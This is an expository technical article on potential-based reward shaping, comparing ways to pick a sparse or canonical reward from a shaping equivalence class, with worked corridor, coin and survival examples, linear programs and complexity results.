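# Whether the sparsest reward in a potential-shaping equivalence class is the intended one

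## Potential shaping and the rewards it makes equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed it as a safe way to speed up learning. A designer may add hints to the reward, and if the hints have a certain form, the agent ends up doing what it would have done without them. This also means that every reward function belongs to an infinite family of reward functions that lead to exactly the same behaviour, so someone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which one produced it.

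### States, returns and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each transition $(s,a,s')$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. A run, or episode, may go on forever or stop at a terminal state. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a low $\gamma$ gives distant rewards little weight.

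The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is zero if $a$ is optimal. Otherwise it is negative, and its size is the expected return lost by taking $a$ instead of an optimal action.

A corridor has two rooms, A and B, and a goal G where the episode ends. The agent can wait in A or go forward to B, and from B it can go forward to G or back to A. Arriving at G earns 1, everything else earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. This is a goal reward, meaning it is non-zero only on arrival at a goal state. The agent can reach G in one step from B, so $V^*(B) = 1$, and in two steps from A, so $V^*(A) = 0.9$. Waiting once in A gives $Q^* = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, an advantage of −0.09. Going back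 from B also gives $Q^* = 0.81$, but its advantage is −0.19 because $V^*(B) = 1$.

### Why a shaping term is harmless

Potential shaping picks a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to each state, and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The numbers can be anything, as long as terminal states get zero. With $\Phi(A) = 2$, $\Phi(B) = 5$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$ the corridor looks like this:

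| Transition | Goal reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A (wait) | 0 | 0.9·2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A → B | 0 | 0.9·5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B → A | 0 | 0.9·2 − 5 = −3.2 | −3.2 |
| B → G | 1 | 0.9·0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

Going straight to G is still the best policy, although a reader who saw only the last column would guess that its author liked B and wanted to avoid G. From A, going straight to G returns $2.5 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -1.1$. Waiting a step first returns $-0.2 + 0.9 \times (-1.1) = -1.19$, which is worse by 0.09, just as before, and waiting forever returns −2.

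The reason is a telescoping sum. Along any trajectory $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \cdots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})].$$

Each potential between the two ends appears twice, with opposite signs, so these cancel and leave $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the run goes on forever with $\gamma < 1$, the first term goes to zero as long as $\Phi$ is bounded, which it always is when there are finitely many states. If the run stops at a terminal state, the first term is zero because $\Phi(s_T) = 0$. In both cases the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does and however the random transitions turn out.

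So the values of all policies from a given start state shift by the same constant, and the policies keep their order. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Taking the sum from an arbitrary state gives $V^{*\prime}(s) = V^*(s) - \Phi(s)$ and $Q^{*\prime}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Both shift by the same amount, so the advantage $A^*$ is unchanged.

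### Only shaping terms are harmless everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Someone who knows nothing about the dynamics, and wants to add a term to the reward that can never change the optimal policies, has to add a shaping term. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless as well, but it is a different operation, and the shaping class leaves it out.)

Their proof needed to allow for worlds in which any state can follow any other. Someone designing a reward for a grid usually knows more than this, for example that the agent cannot teleport across it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that such knowledge often does not make any other terms harmless. Its theorem lets the designer rule out as many transitions as she likes, provided that wherever two different states can follow $s$, there are two different actions that could lead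 to them.

The argument is short enough to give in outline. Suppose adding $F$ is harmless for every reward and all the dynamics still in play.

1. Start from the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so every policy must also be optimal under $F$ alone, and no action in any reachable state can lose anything.
2. Take any two endless trajectories from the same state and choose dynamics in which the agent can follow either of them with certainty. (The condition on actions is what makes such dynamics available.) Neither trajectory loses anything at any step, so both collect the same return from $F$.
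3. The return from $F$ therefore depends only on the starting state. Call it $-\Phi(s)$. Splitting off one step gives $-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$, which rearranges to $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

The converse concerns terms that preserve the best policy across many worlds, but in a single known world many other terms do so too. If waiting in A gave a reward of −1 instead of 0, the best policy in the corridor would be unchanged, even though no potential produces that edit. If the door to G were then blocked, all behaviour would earn zero under the goal reward, while under the edited reward waiting in A would be strictly worse than moving about. The shaping class is therefore smaller than the set of rewards that fit one policy observed in one world. It is the ambiguity that remains however much the dynamics vary.

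Adding a bonus that lacks the potential form can prevent an agent from learning the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids and, as a control, gave some of them a bonus for every step toward the goal, with no matching penalty for steps away from it. By their calculation, an agent can collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which is comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. None of the agents learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models and notes that they are not constrained to the potential form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which trajectory is preferable.

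### Terminal states and the undiscounted case

The proof requires $\Phi$ to be zero where an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example where it isn't. From one state the agent can step to either of two terminal states, $g_1$ with reward 0 or $g_2$ with reward 100, so it should choose $g_2$. Suppose the starting state has potential 0, $\Phi(g_1) = 1000$ and $\Phi(g_2) = 10$. The shaped rewards are then $1000\gamma$ for $g_1$ and $100 + 10\gamma$ for $g_2$, so the agent does better at $g_1$ whenever $990\gamma > 100$, which holds for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

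A nonzero potential at even a single terminal state can change the optimal policy. In the corridor, if $\Phi(A) = \Phi(B) = 0$ and $\Phi(G) = -2$, arriving at $G$ earns $1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -0.8$ and every other step earns 0, so the agent does best by never arriving.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* why the condition is needed. Each transition adds the potential of the state it enters, and the next transition subtracts it. At the end of an episode there is no next transition, so the last state's potential stays in the total. This missing subtraction is the only problem, as one can check by supposing that G were an ordinary state that led only to itself. The shaping terms after arrival would then be $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(G)$ at every step, and their discounted sum would be exactly $-\Phi(G)$, cancelling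 the potential added on arrival. Ending the episode at G removes these terms, so the potential remains.

The potential of a terminal state has to be zero. Grześ once proposed dropping the shaping term on the last transition instead and leaving the potentials alone, but he withdrew the idea in 2017 because uneven potentials on the states just before the terminal ones could cause the same problem. Setting the terminal potential to zero can make single rewards look strange. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used minus the distance to the goal as a potential on a grid with lava, where falling in also ends the episode. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava carries a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal carries about +0.12. Over the whole episode the shaping adds up to the same amount in both cases, so lava is never the better choice, but the reward for that one step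 doesn't show this.

When $\gamma = 1$, the theorem needs extra assumptions, because the leftover term no longer shrinks with time and runs that never end become a problem. In the corridor, with $\Phi(A) = 2$ and $\Phi(B) = 5$ as before, walking to G now earns $3 - 4 = -1$ and waiting in A forever earns 0 at every step, so waiting is the better policy, though it is worse under the goal reward. Klassen rules this out by assuming that there is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more, that every policy reaches this state with probability 1, and that its potential is zero. Grześ instead assumes either a limit on the number of steps or a reachable goal with negative rewards everywhere else, so that delay is heavily penalized with or without shaping.

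### What is free and what is fixed

The shaping class of $R$ is the set of all rewards obtainable from it by some choice of $\Phi$. With terminal potentials fixed at zero, $\Phi$ has one free value for each non-terminal state. Different potentials give different shaped rewards if the agent can reach a terminal state from every state. If two potentials gave the same shaped reward, their difference $D$ would satisfy $D(s) = \gamma D(s')$ on every transition, and because $D = 0$ at terminal states, it would also be zero at every state on a path to one. For processes without terminal states, Jenner and colleagues prove that the potential is unique at $\gamma < 1$ if every state lies on some loop, whereas at $\gamma = 1$ adding a constant to it doesn't change the shaped reward.

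Adding a constant to the potential matters when there are terminal states. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that adding $c$ to every non-terminal potential lowers the reward by $c(1-\gamma)$ at each step before the last and by $c$ at the last step.

The corridor has four transitions and two free potentials, $\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B)$, so shaping must leave two independent quantities of its reward unchanged. At $\gamma = 1$, these are the sums of the rewards around the loops A → A and A → B → A, because the shaping terms cancel around any closed loop. (More generally, the difference in total reward between two routes with the same start and end stays fixed, which matters when there are several exits.) Under the goal reward, both loop sums are zero. If each step had reward −1 instead, the sums would be −1 and −2, and no potential could remove them. The goal reward can be removed at $\gamma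 = 1$, since setting $\Phi(A) = \Phi(B) = 1$ turns it into zero everywhere. If every policy is sure to reach G eventually and delay carries no penalty, all policies earn 1 under the goal reward, so it ranks them equally, just as the zero reward does.

When $\gamma < 1$, shaping does change the discounted sum of rewards around a loop. For a loop of $L$ steps from $s_0$, the change is $(\gamma^L - 1)\Phi(s_0)$. For A → B → A in the table, that is $(0.81 - 1) \times 2 = -0.38$, which agrees with $2.5 + 0.9 \times (-3.2)$. Shaping does not change the difference in return between any two endless or completed runs from the same state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common overstatement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a cycle can carry large positive shaping rewards, like the 2.5 for entering B, but later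 steps offset them.

### The designer's reward and the intended one

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a record of an expert's choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents the standard result for an expert whose probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with the action's value. If the dynamics and the discount factor are known, even unlimited data determine the reward only up to a potential function on states.

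Choosing one reward to represent the class requires grounds other than behaviour, because all its members rank policies alike. The choice still matters, because this agreement holds only while the discount factor and the terminal states stay as they were when the potential was added. If $\gamma$ is lowered to 0.5 and the shaped rewards from the table are kept, the best policy from B is to go back to A and move between the two rooms forever, for a return of −2.6 compared with −4 for entering G. Under the plain goal reward, the best policy is still to go to G.

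The right representative could be the designer's reward, the function the designer wrote or would write. It could also be the intended reward, which ranks outcomes as the designer wants, including in situations nobody has met yet. The two can differ. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of teaching an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Their agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved farther off, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A perfect method for recovering the designer's reward would have returned the function that caused the circling.

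Inverse reinforcement learning methods can build in assumptions about the form of the reward, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) lists sparsity among them. Applied to a shaping class, this means choosing the member with the fewest non-zero entries or the smallest total magnitude, on the grounds that people tend to want simple things. In the corridor, the goal reward has one non-zero entry and the shaped reward in the table has four, so both measures should be compared on the rest of the class as well. The class also contains the advantage reward, obtained with $\Phi = V^*$, whose only non-zero entries are −0.09 and −0.19. It has more non-zero entries than the goal reward but a smaller total magnitude, 0.28 against 1. The two measures of sparsity therefore disagree even in a world with two rooms, which leaves open when either one recovers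 the reward the designer wrote, and whether that reward was the one the designer meant.

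## How sparsity is measured and minimised over a class

Finding the sparsest member of a shaping class requires deciding what to count, how to add up entries of different sizes, and how much weight to give each transition. In the corridor, any of these decisions can change which member is sparsest.

### What to count, how, and with what weights

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of transitions with non-zero reward. If only expected rewards matter, one can instead average the reward over next states and count the state–action pairs where this average is non-zero. An action that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on where the agent lands, is then not counted because its expected reward is zero. One can also count the states in which at least one action has a non-zero reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a thesis on writing rewards that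 help an agent learn, marks states this way in its plots of a task where the agent needs a key to reach a goal.

Every action in the corridor has a single outcome, so counting transitions is the same as counting state–action pairs, but counting states gives a different result. With $\Phi(A) = 10/9$ and $\Phi(B) = 1$, the shaped reward is zero on both transitions out of B, −0.11 for waiting in A and −0.21 for going forward from A. It is non-zero only in state A, and the goal reward is non-zero only in state B, so the two tie when states are counted. The goal reward is sparser when transitions are counted, because it has one non-zero transition and the shaped reward has two.

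The count ignores the size of an entry and the total is proportional to it. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, also use $\log(1+|r|)$, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so that one large entry can cost less than several middling ones. Unlike the count and the total, this measure can rank rewards differently when the unit of reward changes. Suppose the corridor's goal pays $c$ instead of 1. The goal reward then costs $\log(1+c)$ and the advantage reward costs $\log(1+0.09c) + \log(1+0.19c)$. They are equal when

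$$1 + c = (1+0.09c)(1+0.19c) = 1 + 0.28c + 0.0171c^2,$$

which gives $c = 0.72/0.0171$, or about 42. Below that the advantage reward is cheaper, and above it the goal reward is.

If all transitions are weighted equally, the result depends on how one lists the actions. Suppose room A has $k$ buttons that do nothing, giving $k$ separate ways to wait. The total of the advantage reward is then $0.09k + 0.19$, while that of the goal reward is still 1. They tie at nine buttons, and with more buttons the goal reward has the smaller total. If one instead samples transitions only from runs that go straight to G, the advantage reward has a total of zero, because its non-zero entries all lie off that path. Jenner and Gleave weight all transitions equally on grids, and in continuous worlds they sample from the same transitions that they plot. Jenner and colleagues point out that equal weighting isn't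 well defined in continuous worlds, because it depends on which coordinates describe the states and actions.

### Searching the class by gradient descent

Given these choices, Jenner and Gleave solve

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\; f\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big),$$

where $D$ is the distribution of transitions and $f(x)$ is $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. Only $\Phi$ varies, so the search never leaves the shaping class. They also keep the scale of the reward fixed.

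The search runs by gradient descent. With $f(x) = |x|$ and a separate value of $\Phi$ for every state, a step works as follows. Draw a transition and compute its shaped reward. If it is positive, raise $\Phi(s)$ by a small amount $\eta$ and lower $\Phi(s')$ by $\gamma\eta$. If it is negative, do the reverse. The method needs the values of the original reward but not its derivatives, so it also works on a learned reward whose inner workings are unknown. Jenner and Gleave used a table of this kind on grids. For mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, they mostly used a small neural network for $\Phi$. (On hand-shaped grid rewards the result came close to the original reward, while learned rewards stayed noisy.)

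If $\Phi$ is stored as a table, the total is a convex function of $\Phi$, so any local minimum is also global. The logarithmic cost isn't convex. If the corridor's goal gives a reward of 100, this cost is about 4.6 for the goal reward and about 5.3 for the advantage reward, but a search that starts close to the advantage reward will stay there. Any small change in $\Phi$ makes at least one of the advantage reward's zero entries non-zero, which raises the cost with slope 1, while shrinking its other entries, −9 and −19, lowers the cost with slopes of only 1/10 and 1/20. A neural network may also be unable to represent the best potential.

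### The total as a linear program

For a finite world there is no need for gradient descent, because a linear program finds the smallest total exactly. Number the transitions $t$, with weights $w_t$, and give each one an extra variable $u_t$ that bounds the size of its shaped reward:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_t w_t u_t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & -u_t \le R_t + \gamma\Phi(s'_t) - \Phi(s_t) \le u_t \quad \text{for every } t, \\
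& \Phi(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every terminal state } s.
\end{aligned}$$

At the minimum, every $u_t$ with positive weight equals the absolute value of its shaped reward, since any slack would increase the sum. Replacing $\Phi(s'_t)$ and $R_t$ with their expected values measures sparsity over state–action pairs instead. Having all transitions out of a state share one $u$ approximates a count of states. Both versions are still linear programs.

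In the corridor with equal weights, the program is to minimise $u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4$ subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
-u_1 &\le -0.1\,\Phi(A) \le u_1 && \text{(wait in A)}\\
-u_2 &\le 0.9\,\Phi(B) - \Phi(A) \le u_2 && \text{(A to B)}\\
-u_3 &\le 0.9\,\Phi(A) - \Phi(B) \le u_3 && \text{(B to A)}\\
-u_4 &\le 1 - \Phi(B) \le u_4 && \text{(B to G)}
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $\Phi(A) = 0.9$ and $\Phi(B) = 1$, which gives the advantage reward, whose absolute values total 0.28. No other member of the class has a smaller total. Multiplying the four shaped rewards by −1, −0.8, −1 and 0.28 and adding the results cancels both potentials and leaves 0.28 for any $\Phi$. Since no multiplier exceeds 1 in absolute value, the absolute values of the four rewards must add up to at least 0.28.

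A linear program of this kind has a solution at a corner of its feasible region. If different potentials always give different rewards, as they do here, the reward at such a corner has at least as many zero entries as there are free potentials. Minimising the total therefore guarantees at least two zeros out of four in this case. It doesn't guarantee the most zeros possible, because the goal reward is also at a corner and has three.

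### Why the count is harder

A transition has reward zero after shaping exactly when

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s') = R(s,a,s').$$

The count is smallest when $\Phi$ satisfies as many of these equations as possible. In the corridor they are $0.1\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(A) = 0.9\Phi(B)$, $\Phi(B) = 0.9\Phi(A)$ and $\Phi(B) = 1$. Setting both potentials to zero satisfies the first three. Any potential that satisfies the last can satisfy at most one of the others, so the goal reward has the smallest count.

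Four equations are easy to check by hand, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of transitions. In *Almost Consistent Systems of Linear Equations*, Dabrowski, Jonsson and colleagues (2022) study the general problem of deleting as few equations as possible so that the rest have a common solution. They show that with rational numbers and at most two unknowns per equation, this problem includes Multiway Cut, the problem of removing the fewest edges from a graph so that the marked vertices all end up in separate pieces. Multiway Cut is NP-hard with three or more marked vertices, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large instances, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

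Their translation needs only two forms of equation, and at $\gamma = 1$ both are shaping equations. Each edge becomes $x = y$, the equation for a step from $x$ to $y$ with reward 0. Each marked vertex $v$ gets an equation $v = \alpha$ with its own $\alpha$, the equation for a step from $v$ to a terminal state with reward $\alpha$. These last equations need a weight large enough that an optimal solution never deletes them, and enough identical copies of the action have the same effect. Minimising the count is therefore NP-hard in general for undiscounted worlds with three or more exits that have different rewards. At $\gamma < 1$ the coefficients are different, and this translation doesn't show whether the problem is still hard.

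Dabrowski and colleagues also give an algorithm for equations with at most two unknowns. Its running time is polynomial except for a factor $2^{O(k \log k)}$, where $k$ is the number of equations that fail. Shaping equations for single transitions have at most two unknowns at any $\gamma$, and $k$ is then the number of transitions with nonzero reward, so the search is most practical when a very sparse member exists. If we count state–action pairs instead and transitions are random, each equation contains a potential for every possible next state and can have more than two unknowns. Dabrowski and colleagues show under a standard assumption that no algorithm of this kind exists for general equations with three or more unknowns, but their proof doesn't cover the particular averages that occur in shaping.

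The count is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose someone estimates the corridor's reward and gets 0.01 for waiting in A instead of 0. No potential then satisfies more than two of the equations, and each pair of equations has a different solution, so six members tie with two non-zero entries each. Jenner and Gleave avoid the count partly because of this kind of noise, since a learned reward is rarely exactly equivalent to a sparse one, and partly because the count has no useful gradient.

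### Rules that pick a member without seeking sparsity

If all one needs is a single member from each class, it is simpler to minimise the weighted sum of squares of the entries. Jenner and colleagues prove that each shaping class has exactly one member with the smallest sum. They call it divergence-free, because the rewards on the transitions out of each non-terminal state add up to $\gamma$ times the rewards on the transitions into it (with equal weights). In the corridor this condition gives one equation for A and one for B:

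$$1.82\,\Phi(A) = 1.80\,\Phi(B), \qquad 2.81\,\Phi(B) - 1.80\,\Phi(A) = 1.$$

The solution is $\Phi(A) \approx 0.960$ and $\Phi(B) \approx 0.971$, and the three representatives compare as follows:

| | Goal reward | Advantage reward | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A (wait) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.096 |
| A → B | 0 | 0 | −0.086 |
| B → A | 0 | −0.19 | −0.107 |
| B → G | 1 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 4 |
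| Total | 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

Least squares spreads the reward over all four transitions. The reward at G almost disappears, and each of the other transitions gets a reward of about −0.1. This happens because splitting an entry of 1 into ten entries of 0.1 leaves the total the same but cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.1.

Least squares offers stability instead. Jenner and colleagues show that an error in the original reward moves the least-squares representative by no more than the size of the error, so the 0.01 that produced a six-way tie would hardly matter. The least-squares answer is also always unique. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this uniqueness for a larger class, which also allows reward to move between the possible next states of an action, and notes that minimising the largest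 absolute entry can leave several answers. Minimising the total can also leave several, as in the corridor with nine buttons, where the goal reward, the advantage reward and all mixtures of the two have a total of exactly 1.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use least squares to select a reward for an expert who chooses better actions with higher probability. They start from the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which after scaling is a reward that explains the behaviour. They then remove the part that a potential can account for, weighting each state–action pair by how often the expert visits it. They present the result as a canonical choice among the rewards that fit the expert.

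Averaging is another way to remove shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance between rewards called EPIC, which first brings each reward into the form

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

as Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, write it out. Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions, with $S$ and $S'$ drawn from the same distribution. The formula amounts to shaping with $\Phi(s)$ equal to the average reward for leaving $s$, and then subtracting a constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping end up identical, and EPIC then measures how well the results for two rewards correlate.

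The averages include transitions that can never happen. If the corridor's three rooms count as ordinary states and any room can follow any other with equal weight, the goal reward turns into nine non-zero entries. They range from −0.43 for going back from B to 0.57 for entering G from B, and the impossible jump from A to G gets −0.1. Nyanhongo and colleagues note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 transitions in theory, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a method meant to avoid such transitions, but according to Jenner and colleagues it still uses some, and its canonical form can fall outside the original shaping class.

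Economists often fix the reward of a reference action in each state, for instance by giving "do nothing" a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Either constraint selects exactly one member of the class. In the corridor, the choice of reference actions determines which one. Assigning zero reward to waiting in A and to going back from B gives the goal reward, while assigning zero to the two forward moves gives the advantage reward. Someone who knows which actions the designer regarded as neutral can therefore find the designer's reward without measuring sparsity.

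### Three uses of a sparse representative

Jenner and Gleave want people to be able to read a learned reward and spot mistakes before anyone relies on it. A sparse reward leaves the reader only a few transitions to check. They treat sparsity as sufficient for readability but not necessary, since a reward that takes one value in one region and another value elsewhere is dense and still easy to understand. They therefore suggest showing the user several members of the class, each the simplest by a different measure, such as sparsity or how much the reward changes from one step to the next. The corridor's advantage reward works well for this kind of inspection because it shows which moves are mistakes and how bad each one is.

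The sparsest reward in a shaping class can be the wrong answer if the purpose is to guess what the designer wrote. Belomestny and colleagues mention fitting a reward to an expert's choices with an added penalty that favours sparse or smooth rewards. Within a shaping class, only the penalty determines which reward is chosen, so the guess is only as good as the assumption that designers write rewards that score low on that penalty.

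A reward designer already knows the task and wants the agent to learn it quickly. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a teacher who replaces the original reward with the most informative one that satisfies certain constraints, and who can revise it as the learner improves. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides these constraints into those that keep the target policy optimal and those that keep the reward's structure interpretable. Sparsity is one such structure. A reward given only on success is easy to interpret but slow to learn from. Shaping with a potential close to the optimal value gives the learner the most information, but it assigns a number to every state–action pair. Devidze and colleagues (2021) designed rewards by explicitly trading off sparsity against ease of learning. Such a reward may be sparse in some places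 and dense in others because of what the learner needs, so its pattern of zeros is weak evidence about the goal.

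## Shaping by the optimal value function

The advantage reward had the smallest total in the corridor's shaping class. It comes from setting $\Phi = V^*$, which is possible in every task where the optimal value is finite. A short calculation shows where the resulting reward is zero.

### From the reward to the advantage

Written out one step ahead, the optimal action value is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

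Shaping with $\Phi = V^*$ gives $R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. The last term doesn't depend on $s'$, so the expected shaped reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R'(s,a,s')] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

Optimal actions therefore earn zero on average, and all others earn a negative amount. Terminal states need no special treatment. The agent earns nothing after the episode ends, so $V^*$ is already zero there.

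The new optimal value is zero in every state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) derives this from a more general theorem about rewards whose largest expected value in each state is zero. Under such a reward, no action has a positive expected reward, so no policy can have a positive expected return. An agent can achieve an expected return of zero by always taking an action whose expected reward is zero, so zero is the optimal value. Because every next state has the same optimal value, the agent can act optimally by taking whichever action has the highest expected immediate reward. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the same result for costs instead of rewards, and credits Porteus with a 1975 theorem similar to that of Ng and colleagues.

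No other member of the class has this property (taking $\gamma < 1$). Suppose some potential $\Phi$ produces a reward whose largest expected value in each state is zero. Its optimal value is then zero in every state. Shaping changes the optimal value to $V^*(s) - \Phi(s)$, so $\Phi$ must equal $V^*$. Shaping any member by its own optimal value function therefore gives the same advantage reward, so one cannot tell from the advantage reward which member the designer wrote. For example, the shaped corridor reward with entries −0.2, 2.5, −3.2 and −4 has optimal values −1.1 in A and −4 in B. The advantage reward for waiting in A is then $-0.2 + 0.9 \times (-1.1) + 1.1 = -0.09$, the same as when computed from the goal reward.

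Knox and colleagues quote Ng and colleagues, who recommend $\Phi = V^*$ because the agent then only has to learn the non-zero action values. In Knox and colleagues' own test on 100 randomly generated grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the advantage reward than with the original one. But a designer has to know $V^*$ to use it as the potential, which usually means having already solved the task.

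### Luck in single transitions

When transitions are random, an optimal action earns zero only on average. Suppose an agent may flip a fair coin, which pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or pass, which pays 0.3. Each choice ends the episode. Flipping is worth 0.5, so $V^* = 0.5$ at the start, and shaping subtracts 0.5 from every payment:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped reward averaged over outcomes |
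|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, heads | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flip, tails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pass | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Someone reading the middle column one line at a time could conclude that flipping and getting tails is a worse mistake than passing. To see what has happened, split the shaped reward into two parts:

$$R'(s,a,s') = A^*(s,a) + \big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - Q^*(s,a)\big].$$

The bracketed term measures luck. It averages to zero for every action, and in a deterministic world it is zero on every transition. Knox and colleagues want to measure how far a run falls short of optimal behaviour, so they remove this term to prevent luck from making good decisions score worse than bad ones.

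This term can affect whether the advantage reward counts as sparse. The original coin reward is non-zero on two transitions, and the shaped one on three. If we instead count state–action pairs, using expected rewards, the original still has two non-zero entries (0.5 for flipping and 0.3 for passing) but the shaped one has only one. Averaging over next states doesn't change any expected return, though it isn't itself potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

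### One entry for each mistake

The advantage reward is non-zero for every suboptimal state–action pair and zero for all others. A state with ten actions contributes one non-zero entry if nine of the actions are optimal, and nine if only one is. The original reward affects this count only by determining which actions are optimal. So the advantage reward is sparse in tasks where most actions are optimal, and dense in tasks where most are suboptimal.

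Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, nevertheless call this reward dense without any such qualification. They count the states where at least one action has a non-zero reward, so a single bad action is enough for a state to count. In a world with 49 states and 20 actions in each, one of them a mistake, the advantage reward is non-zero at 49 of 980 state–action pairs, or 5%, but all 49 states are counted.

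Their main example also has 49 states, but the choice of count matters less there. It is a grid of four rooms in which the agent has four moves, and the original reward is non-zero at only one of the 196 state–action pairs, a step to the right from the goal cell. If every cell has a single best move, the advantage reward is non-zero at $3 \times 49 = 147$ pairs. If two moves tied for best in every cell, it would still be non-zero at 98. The advantage reward is dense however one counts it, because most moves lead away from the goal or into a wall.

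Devidze and colleagues balanced sparsity against ease of learning by using rewards outside the potential-shaping class. Their method allows non-zero rewards in, for example, five states besides the goal, and requires only that any policy optimal under the new reward was also optimal under the old one. Agents trained on such rewards learned well on the four-room grid. Potential shaping couldn't have produced these rewards, because it must preserve how much return each suboptimal action loses as well as the ranking of actions.

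### The survival task

Suppose a robot earns +1 for each step it stays upright and 0 for a fall, which ends the episode. It has $k$ ways of staying upright and one way of falling, all without randomness, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying up forever returns

$$V^* = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10.$$

With $\Phi = 10$, the shaped reward is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$ for a safe step and $0 + 0 - 10 = -10$ for a fall, so only the penalty for falling remains.

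This task has only one free potential, so the whole class is easy to search. With $\Phi = c$, a safe step earns $1 - 0.1c$ and a fall earns $-c$. The reward as written ($c = 0$) has $k$ nonzero entries, one for each safe action. The advantage reward ($c = 10$) has only one, the penalty for falling, and every other member of the class has $k+1$. The advantage reward is therefore the sparsest when there are two or more safe actions. With equal weights, the total magnitude is $k$ for the reward as written and 10 for the advantage reward, so the reward as written has the smaller total when there are fewer than ten safe actions.

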